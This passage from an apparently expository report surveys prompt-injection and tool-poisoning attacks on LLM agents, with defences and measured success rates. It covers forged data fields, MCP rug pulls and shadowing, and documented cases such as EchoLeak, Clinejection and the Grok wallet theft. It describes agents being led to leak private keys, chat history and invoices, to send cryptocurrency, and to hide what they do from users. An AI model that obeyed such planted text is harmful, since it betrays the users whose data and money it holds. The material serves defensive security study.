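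All these tests started with the attacker's pages at or near the top of the search results. The rates therefore apply to an agent that has found such pages, and don't account for how hard it is to get those pages to rank that high on a live search engine.

### Comparing sources

One defence against a false passage is to have the model answer from each of several passages separately and then take a vote, so that a single planted passage gets only one vote. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG, a system of this kind. With GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of the false-update passage from 80–91% to 12–33%.

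Another system, AstuteRAG, prompts the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. It cut the same attack's success rate to 4–8% with GPT-5.2, but the rate was still 52–77% with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The method probably helps least with recent events, because the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the passages. The tests on GPT-5.5 included neither system.

Voting can also come with a mathematical guarantee. *PRA-RAG* (2026) considers every possible group of n passages from the k that the software retrieved. If at most ε of the k are planted, groups without any planted passage form a majority whenever

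C(k − ε, n) > ½ C(k, n)

where C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from k. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are entirely honest, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are, and the guarantee fails. The result holds however persuasive the planted text is, but it depends on a limit on the number of planted passages, and the honest ones must contain the right answer.

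In Chen and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. It is sensible for a model to give more weight to separate sources than to copies, but agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their conclusions independently. Someone who can publish one web page can usually publish three, and these can look independent to a model that sees only their text.

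*ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that drafts several candidate answers and then searches for evidence on each. The extra searches give genuine passages more chances to appear, although an attacker could plant support for the false answer in those results too.

Models comparing sources also need to judge their quality, but they don't always do so, even when they can. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. A correct interval for that sample would be about 3.5 points wide. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they found the flaw at least 95% of the time. When they combined the four sources into one estimate,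 they gave the impossible interval about as much weight as a valid one. Prompts telling the models to check the statistics either failed or made them distrust valid statistics too.

### Provenance and citations

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from. To test its effect, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models preferred facts attributed to both government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users.

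Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, but Chen and colleagues found that repetition had almost no effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle how much repetition matters for current search agents.

Preferring reputable sources helps a model only if the sources are labeled correctly, and a web page can carry a false institutional name. Asking the model to judge reliability may help little. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model first rated how trustworthy its retrieved documents were, and its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

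Citations let a reader open the source and judge it. They are most useful against satire and stale pages, which a person can often recognize at once. They are less useful against poisoning, because an accurate citation can still lead to the attacker's page, and several citations can all lead to pages the attacker controls.

Provenance is more reliable when it comes from the service that stores the data. A mailbox records who sent an email, and the code-hosting site GitHub records who wrote a comment. An outsider can't edit those records, but can still mislead a model about what they contain.

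### Forged data fields

Choi and colleagues call this *agent data injection*. They divide the data an agent reads into trusted fields, which the tool itself fills in, and untrusted text, which outsiders can write. In simplified form, the attack is

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

As before, I is the instructions and A is the attacker's text, but the data now has a trusted part (T) and an untrusted part (U). The model treats the attacker's text, which is inside the untrusted data, as one of the tool's own fields. Unlike a planted instruction, which changes the agent's task, a forged field changes the facts the agent uses to carry it out.

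Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error by applying whatever solution the project's maintainer recommended on GitHub. A stranger posts a comment that imitates the format the tool uses to list comments. GitHub's records show one comment by the stranger, but the model reads it as two, the second apparently by the maintainer. The model then runs the stranger's command, mistaking it for the solution the developer asked it to apply.

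This attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The same three agents also approved a malicious code change without reading it, because its description contained a forged record showing that the agent had already fetched harmless code. In the browser, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser read a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the shop's real "Buy Now" button. Clicking the fake button bought the product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that the attacker could not guess.

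Choi and colleagues then measured how often attacks succeeded on six models from late 2025. Forged fields in JSON data misled the models in 31% to 43% of cases, and fake buttons on web pages did so in 33% to 100%. In a simulated workplace with email, banking and other services, an agent running on GPT-5.2 followed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but was misled by 49.1% of 108 forged-data attacks.

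Defences that look for instructions miss these attacks because the data may contain no suspicious command. A filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 forgeries. Another defence checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 forgeries through because the agent was still doing its assigned job. In only one of the other 14 did it identify the forged data as the problem.

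Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help either. The coding agents requested approval before running a command, but the reasons they showed came from the forged data. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't name the button.

Adding a random code to each field's name, as Atlas does with page elements, makes fields harder to forge. In the simulated workplace, this lowered the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a whole false entry to a list. For example, an agent totaling a customer's transactions included a false one even though its field names had the wrong code.

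## How can a tool or its operator mislead the model?

The attacks described so far mostly come from strangers, whose text reaches the model through a legitimate tool. The operator of an MCP server has more control, because they write the tools' descriptions, run their code and supply their results. The model receives the descriptions and results but not the code. An operator may be malicious from the start, or an attacker may take over a legitimate server later. A legitimate business may also use the text it supplies to push its own products.

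### Tool poisoning

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description or other metadata. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that works on the security of AI agents. The company built a server with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a piece of text called `sidenote`. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two private files first, pass their contents as `sidenote`, and distract the user with an explanation of how addition works. One file typically holds login details for the user's other MCP servers, and the other holds a private key for logging in to remote computers.

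Invariant Labs connected this server to the code editor Cursor and asked for a sum. The agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key. In Willison's version of the tool, the code sends the side note to an outside website and then returns the correct sum, so the user sees nothing wrong with the answer.

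Tool descriptions enter the context window as soon as a server lists its tools, so a tool can influence the model without being called. Hosts also typically load these descriptions with the system's instructions instead of treating them as untrusted data, according to *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026).

### Interference between servers

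In *tool shadowing*, a tool description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one whose only tool added numbers. That tool's description included a rule that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

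A malicious server can also offer a tool that the model may pick over a trusted server's tool. It might offer `Get_Stock_Price` next to a genuine `get_stock_price`, or describe its search tool as the best and most reliable one available. Even if the host labels the two tools to keep them apart, the model still chooses between them by their names and descriptions.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after its first report, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which combined shadowing with a tool description that changed after the user had approved it. The agent was connected to a trusted server, which let it read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered a random fact of the day.

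When the user installed the attacker's server, its one tool had a short and accurate description. The second time the host launched the server, the server's program switched to a different description, and the host did not tell the user. The new description said WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, which belonged to the attacker. It also said that if the agent had already listed the user's recent chats, the proxy would reject any message that didn't include them.

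The user then asked the agent to send a message. The agent addressed it to the attacker's number and added the chat history in its context. Cursor asked for approval, but the dialog showed a bare phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the rest of the message past the right edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the server only had to supply a tool description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the agent sent the message from the user's own account. Invariant Labs ran the attack on its own setup and did not report how often it worked.

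### Changes after approval

Security researchers call this kind of switch a *rug pull*. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in way for clients to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. The code can change while the description stays the same. Some servers load part of their program from another website each time they run, so an attacker who takes over that website can change what the tool does without changing the package users installed.

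On June 30, Microsoft (2026) described how a rug pull could work in a finance department. A team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can read the company's list of approved suppliers, use email, and call an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

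1. A developer of the outside server publishes an update. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description that the model reads now contains hidden instructions. They tell the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The agent picks up the new description automatically, because the company's settings don't require anyone to approve it again.
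3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary with its request.
4. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

The agent has permission for each of these steps, so the company's default settings may not raise an alert. Microsoft reports that such techniques were used against a growing range of business agents in 2026. However, the invoice case is an illustration, and Microsoft does not name any affected organizations or say how many attacks occurred.

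### How often these attacks succeed

In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) added one attack to each of a set of tasks that use real MCP servers, such as looking up financial data or managing code. They ran the resulting 245 cases with 13 models, all but one from 2025. The overall attack success rate ranged from 30% for Qwen3-235B to 48% for o4-mini. Three quarters of the cases involved a hostile server. The table shows six of these attacks, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

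| What the hostile server did | Cases | Average success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a description to redirect the agent to an unsuitable tool | 11 | 71% | 45–91% |
| Offered a tool with nearly the same name as a trusted one | 23 | 50% | 22–78% |
| Promoted its tool with persuasive wording | 22 | 48% | 23–77% |
| Changed a tool's behaviour after a period of normal use | 7 | 44% | 29–57% |
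| Put instructions in a tool's result | 14 | 42% | 29–57% |
| Used a description to change how the agent used another tool | 21 | 33% | 19–52% |

Five other kinds of poisoned description, including ones with system commands or unsafe web addresses, averaged only 19%. The models were probably better at refusing an obviously dangerous step than at noticing they had picked the wrong tool. Some rows are based on very few cases, so small differences between them mean little.

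Zong and colleagues also tried adding a safety warning to each request. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, which could be chance. The warning helped against malicious code and theft of login details, but attacks that used similar tool names succeeded 9.4 percentage points more often.

Models that completed more tasks also tended to be easier to attack. Zong and colleagues suggest that these models follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. Another possible reason is that an agent that gives up early may never reach the step where the attack takes effect. The best model completed only 21% of the tasks, though many of the attacks were designed to make the task fail.

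The host also affects the outcome. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a November 2025 test that connected seven hosts to four poisoned tools. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow.

| What the poisoned tool tried to do | Hosts that stopped it | Hosts that partly stopped it | Hosts that failed |
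|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | 3 | 3 | Cursor |
| Record all use of other tools | 4 | 2 | Cursor |
| Show a link that hid its real address | 5 | 1 | Cursor |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | Cursor, Cline |

Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had different results, so the model alone doesn't determine how safe an agent is. Still, much of the protection came from the model's refusals. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly.

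Some of the results are weak evidence about security. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where Huang and colleagues found that the tool could not create a disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when explicitly instructed to. The study tested one version of each product, and those versions are now a year old.

### Steering users towards a provider's own product

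A tool's operator may be trying to make a sale rather than get the user's data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked. In the tests, a provider could write only the text about its own product. It could not see the user's private information, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions.

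The provider's text gave the agent general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. The provider didn't need to know anything about the user because the agent supplied the personal details.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the assistant and six models as simulated users. Each simulated user picked one of three options in tasks such as shopping, travel and choosing software. They ran 144 cases for each user model, with and without the instructions, in each of three test environments. The table shows how often users chose the provider's product.

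| Environment | Neutral text | Text with instructions | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The second instruction, the personal connection, mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the first instruction alone raised the share choosing the product from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the second raised it to 79.9%, and adding the third raised it to 88.2%. With only the first and third, the share was 34.0%.

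In another test, Wang and colleagues showed simulated users 43 saved recommendations in several versions. Users accepted 55.8% of the recommendations that lacked a personal connection, which averaged 446 words. Expanding these to an average of 970 words raised acceptance only to 60.5%. Users accepted 90.7% of the recommendations that correctly matched the product to their needs, which averaged 338 words.

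The instructions also had an effect over longer conversations. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 tasks in which the provider wanted the user to accept a real burden, such as unpaid work. With GPT-5 as both agent and user, the agent supported the provider's goal in 32% of conversations with neutral text and 92% with the instructions. The user fully agreed in two conversations (8%) with neutral text and six (24%) with the instructions.

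Real people may be harder or easier to persuade than simulated ones, so these figures are not estimates of how many customers would buy. The promoted product always met the user's basic requirements, and users chose it less often when it was worse than the alternatives. The threat is still hard to detect because a recommendation can be accurate, relevant and within the agent's permissions while serving the seller. The operator of a shop's MCP server could put the same instructions in its tool descriptions or results, although the study does not depend on MCP.

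### Pinning, signing and registries

*Pinning* is the most direct defence against a rug pull. When the user approves a server, the host stores a hash of each tool's definition, which works as a fingerprint of the text. Each time the server lists its tools, the host calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, the host keeps the new text out of the context window, shows the user what changed and asks for approval.

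The hash should cover everything the model reads, including the descriptions of individual inputs and the server's general instructions. A hash of the description would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp attack, but pinning only the server's software version would not have stopped the attack, because the same program contained both descriptions from the start.

Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. It also depends on someone reading the changes before approving them. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to the descriptions of important tools as carefully as changes to an agent's system prompt.

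*Signing* lets a host check that a tool's definition came from the operator and that nobody altered it on the way. This stops an attacker who can tamper with the files but doesn't have the operator's key. A dishonest operator, or an employee with access to the key, can still sign a poisoned description.

*MCP-38* also recommends a permanent log of every change to a tool. If the log is public and hosts check it, a server can't show one description to reviewers and another to its victims without leaving a record. This matters because a server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration could activate only briefly or only for chosen users.

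A *registry* is a list of servers that users or companies can install. A company can reduce the number of operators it has to trust by restricting its agents to a registry of approved servers and enabling only the tools they need. But a registry's value depends on its checks. Most of the public directories OX Security tried accepted its test entry, and in Microsoft's scenario the company had approved the server that later became malicious.

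### Comparing a description with the code

A registry or host that has a tool's code can check whether the tool's description matches the code. The sum tool's description contained an instruction for the model to read private files, which has nothing to do with adding numbers.

Song and colleagues tested this method on 503 tools, of which 377 had poisoned descriptions. They prompted a model to summarize what each tool's code did, then to compare the summary with the tool's description. With Qwen3-14B, the best of five small models, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the unpoisoned ones.

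Methods that read only the tool's description did much worse. One, PromptArmor, missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools. Another, which asked a model whether the text contained an attack, caught all the poisoned tools but also flagged 91.3% of the unpoisoned ones.

Three quarters of the tools in this test were poisoned, a far larger share than a registry is likely to contain. If 100 out of 10,000 tools were poisoned, a check with the same error rates would catch about 97 of them but would also flag about 1,257 unpoisoned tools, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Nearly all the false alarms in the test came from tools whose descriptions overstated what their code did.

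Mismatches between a tool's description and its code are common in real servers. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their own model-based checker to examine 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 9.9% of the tools and at least one in 35% of the servers. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the tool does. About a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere.

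Some of the mismatches were serious. One tool's description said it converted PDF files locally, but the code uploaded them to an outside service. Another said users had to confirm orders on a financial exchange, but the code placed the orders immediately. Shi and colleagues don't claim that most mismatches are deliberate, since developers often change code and forget to update the description.

The true number is probably somewhat higher. When the researchers checked 200 of the tools their system had passed, they found mismatches in five. At that rate, the system would have missed about 380 of the roughly 15,000 tools it passed.

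Comparing descriptions with code has other limits. Many remote servers don't publish their code, and even when they do, a user can't easily confirm that the server is running the published version. Song and colleagues assumed that only the description was malicious. An attacker who controls both the description and the code can make them match, or write comments in the code to mislead the checking model. In two of the tests, the poisoned description disrupted the checker so that it didn't return a usable answer.

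### Honest descriptions with dishonest results

A tool can match its description and still return false results. Suppose a company checks suppliers' bank details with a tool on an MCP server, and the tool's description says it looks up each account in a reference database. The code does this, but the operator has added a fraudster's account to the database, so the tool confirms the account as genuine and the company's agent pays the fraudster.

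Pinning detects no change in this case, and comparing the description with the code shows no mismatch. A signature on the result proves only that the operator sent it. Testing the tool may not help, because the operator can return correct answers to everyone except the intended victim. Like a poisoned web page, the false result doesn't need to contain instructions.

The company can protect itself by checking the answer against a source the server's operator doesn't control, for example by calling the supplier on a number it already has. Checking every result this way would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so these checks make most sense for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

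## What attacks have occurred in deployed products?

Researchers have made several widely used products leak data by planting text where an agent would read it. Far fewer attacks by anyone else are publicly known, but at least two incidents in 2026 had real victims. Of the five cases in the table, researchers carried out and reported the first three, and unknown attackers carried out the last two.

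| Product | Where the planted text was | What the agent could reach | Way out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 | A public bug report or suggestion | The user's private code | A public proposal to change code | None; the researchers used demonstration data |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | An email | The organization's internal content | An outgoing request that carried the data | None known |
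| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak), 2025 | Hidden text in an email | The user's Gmail inbox | A web address that the agent visited | None known |
| Cline, February 2026 | Very probably the title of a bug report | A machine that led to Cline's publishing credentials | Code that the agent ran | An unwanted program in about 4,000 downloads |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A public post in Morse code | A cryptocurrency wallet | The transfer itself | At least $150,000 taken, about 80% of it later returned |

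### GitHub's MCP server

GitHub keeps software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. People report bugs and make suggestions by opening an *issue*, and propose code changes by opening a *pull request*. On a public repository, anyone can read both. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues, read every repository its user can access, and open pull requests.

Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a user's public repository. The issue looks like a friendly suggestion that the project's author deserves more recognition, and it asks for information from all the author's other repositories. When the user later asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the planted one, collects material from the private repositories, and puts it in a pull request on the public repository, where the attacker can read it. Willison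 pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the GitHub MCP server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

The attack did not exploit a bug in the server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The server had no access to the conversation, so it could not distinguish requests prompted by the user from those prompted by the GitHub issue.

GitHub could stop the server from returning issues by strangers, but reading those issues is one of the main reasons to connect an agent. It could also block public pull requests from an agent that has just read private code. That would stop this leak but hinder developers who work on public and private code together. The agent could also still send the data out through another server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that there was no obvious fix and that monitoring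 products, including Invariant Labs' own, did not fully solve the problem.

The user can do more than the server's developer to prevent this kind of attack. If the agent's access token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to leak.

### Emails that turned assistants against their users

Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents, became easier to carry out between 2024 and 2025. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early attack in which a planted email made Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data went to the attacker only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

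Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a Copilot flaw that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. An outsider sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it as it would any other message and followed the instructions in it. Copilot then gathered data from outside that email and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

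The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes this in its title as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The exploit targeted a real product, but Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Microsoft was able to fix the flaw on its own servers because it runs the whole service. GitHub was less able to do this because its server works with hosts and models that other companies control.

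ShadowLeak used a similar email to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which the user had connected to Gmail and the web. The email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data in it. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request would not necessarily have appeared in the user's browser or their employer's security logs. OpenAI received a report of the problem in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no known evidence of victims.

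### The theft of Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had more than 5 million installations by early 2026. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue on the project's GitHub page and gave a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands on the machine GitHub provided for the job.

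The security researcher Adnan Khan, who publishes as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could get from an issue title to control of Cline's releases:

1. The title tells Claude to install a piece of software before continuing. The software runs the attacker's code during installation, so Claude never gets to inspect that code.
2. The code can't alter Cline's source, because the workflow has read-only access to it. But the workflow shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with a second workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which causes GitHub to delete the genuine files, and then saves altered files under the same names.
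3. The nightly workflow loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code. This workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline, so the code can copy them.
4. The attacker uses a token to publish an update in Cline's name.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the details on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication.

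The company then replaced its publishing tokens, but according to Cline's *Post-mortem*, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The exposed token was for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On February 17, someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the agent OpenClaw. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages.

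The harm was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, the attacker changed nothing else in the package, and Cline reports that nobody accessed users' data. But the same token would have let the attacker publish malware.

Cline has confirmed the unauthorized release and the exposed token. The evidence that the thief got in through prompt injection is strong but less direct. Khan found that failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 matched the traces of a known cache-poisoning tool, and called the issue workflow the most obvious way in, though not a certain one. An outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test before publication and used the same injection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still says the injection "reportedly" happened.

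Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues and says that any future version of the sorting system will be unable to run commands. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular version of the source code. Cline described the original design as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which means the ability to run any command on the machine.

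### The theft from Grok's wallet

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X. Bankr, a service whose agent Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions, had automatically created a wallet for that account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that it could be controlled only through Grok's X account.

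The attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked the agent's tools for transferring money, and then posted a coded reply. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the reply was in Morse code, and the 3 billion tokens that left the wallet were worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money has come back and the rest is in dispute.

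The loss is well documented, but the published accounts give few details of what each agent read and wrote. Morse code may have helped the request get past checks for suspicious wording. The larger mistake was letting a chatbot that answers strangers in public control a wallet. If large transfers had needed a person's approval, the attacker could not have taken the money with a post alone.

### Planted instructions on the open web

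Instructions aimed at AI systems are rare on the web, and few of them try to steal anything. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. The table sorts the instructions by aim. Some had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

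| What the planted text tried to do | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose AI bots, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
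| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

The disruption category includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a damaging command, such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts to extract secrets make up about 1% of the total. Most of the rest of the category looks more like mischief, or a protest by site owners against companies that copy their pages in bulk. Site operators wrote about 80% of all the instructions. Only 1.4% came from comments and other user contributions.

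About 87% of the instructions were invisible to people visiting these pages, mostly because they were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking the models to summarize the pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They did so more often when software had reduced the page to plain text, probably because this removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden.

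Google found a similar mix in a scan reported in April 2026. It searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for common prompt-injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the matches before people checked them. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks (such as telling an assistant to change its tone), promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and advice on how to summarize a page. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

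Google also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be only a small number of pages. Both studies relied heavily on the same public archive, Common Crawl, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

More serious attempts have appeared since. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

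### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save facts about their users and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary companies were trying to add themselves to this memory, a practice it calls *AI recommendation poisoning*.

A website has a "Summarize with AI" button, which is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

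The planted text arrives in the user's own message and looks like the user's request, so an assistant trained to distrust web pages and tool results would have no reason to distrust it. A visitor who inspects the link before clicking can see the full prompt, but few people are likely to do that.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. All 50 prompts were promotional because the researchers were looking for promotional prompts, so the count doesn't show how often messages contain other kinds of planted instruction. Microsoft also doesn't give the total number of messages, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

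The practice spreads easily because free software generates the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. The effect is less clear because Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instructions or changed their recommendations. Microsoft also reports that some behaviour it had seen earlier no longer worked. Users can open their assistant's list of saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

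### MCP servers that pass on strangers' text

Many popular MCP servers let outsiders put text into the model's context window. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* with MCPSec, a program that reads only the names, descriptions and input formats of a server's tools. It uses GPT-5.4 to infer where each tool probably gets its data, whether an outsider could write that data, and whether the text would reach the model intact. "No-box" means that MCPSec works without the server's code and without contacting the server. It can therefore assess servers with no publicly available code, which made up 16% of the 18,770 in the official MCP registry.

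The researchers drew 20 servers at random from a list of popular ones and examined up to ten tools from each.

| Result | Tools | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 177 | 100% |
| Flagged by MCPSec | 143 | 81% |
| Confirmed by the researchers' own tests | 95 | 54% |

MCPSec had flagged 94 of the 95 confirmed tools. The other 82 tools are not necessarily safe, because the researchers could not test some of them without putting other users at risk or paying for access. Among the flagged tools, 132 passed on outside text with no filtering, and only six filtered it effectively. When a suspected attack turned out to be implausible, it was usually because the tool returned only something like an identifier or a count.

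Zhang and colleagues counted a tool as confirmed if an attacker's text could reach the model through it. The model did not have to obey the text, so the 54% measures exposure rather than successful attacks. By this definition, any tool that returns web pages or GitHub issues in full is vulnerable, even if it works as its developer intended.

The researchers completed one attack, using a server that lets agents control the Chrome browser. They stored test login details in the browser and asked an agent to summarize a page. The agent followed an instruction on the page and sent the details to an outside server. The researchers advise developers to return only an identifier, count or status when that is enough for the task. When more is needed, they advise keeping outside text separate from the server's own output.

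### What the public record leaves out

The confirmed incidents are probably an unrepresentative sample. Both 2026 cases left public evidence, one in a software registry and the other in cryptocurrency transactions. An agent that copies a few emails to an attacker leaves much less evidence. The user may see a normal answer, and the logs may show only permitted actions. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak is also limited by what its records could show.

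Published reports are also skewed, because security researchers and companies gain attention by demonstrating attacks, while a business that has lost data through its assistant has good reason to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in ten days. That pace shows that skilled people can find weaknesses easily, but it doesn't measure how many criminals are using them. Criminals are at least interested, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to exploit such weaknesses.

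The small number of known victims could mean that few attackers have tried or that few victims have noticed. Google's scan supports the first explanation for the open web in early 2026, because it found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But the scan did not cover private email or most social media, where an attacker can target a specific victim instead of waiting for an agent to visit a page.

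## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

How often an attack succeeds depends at least as much on the attacker's preparation as on the model. On standard tests, planted instructions now succeed against the most resistant models in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. But an automated attacker that had practised on the same tasks succeeded against one of those models in nine out of ten attempts.

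### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

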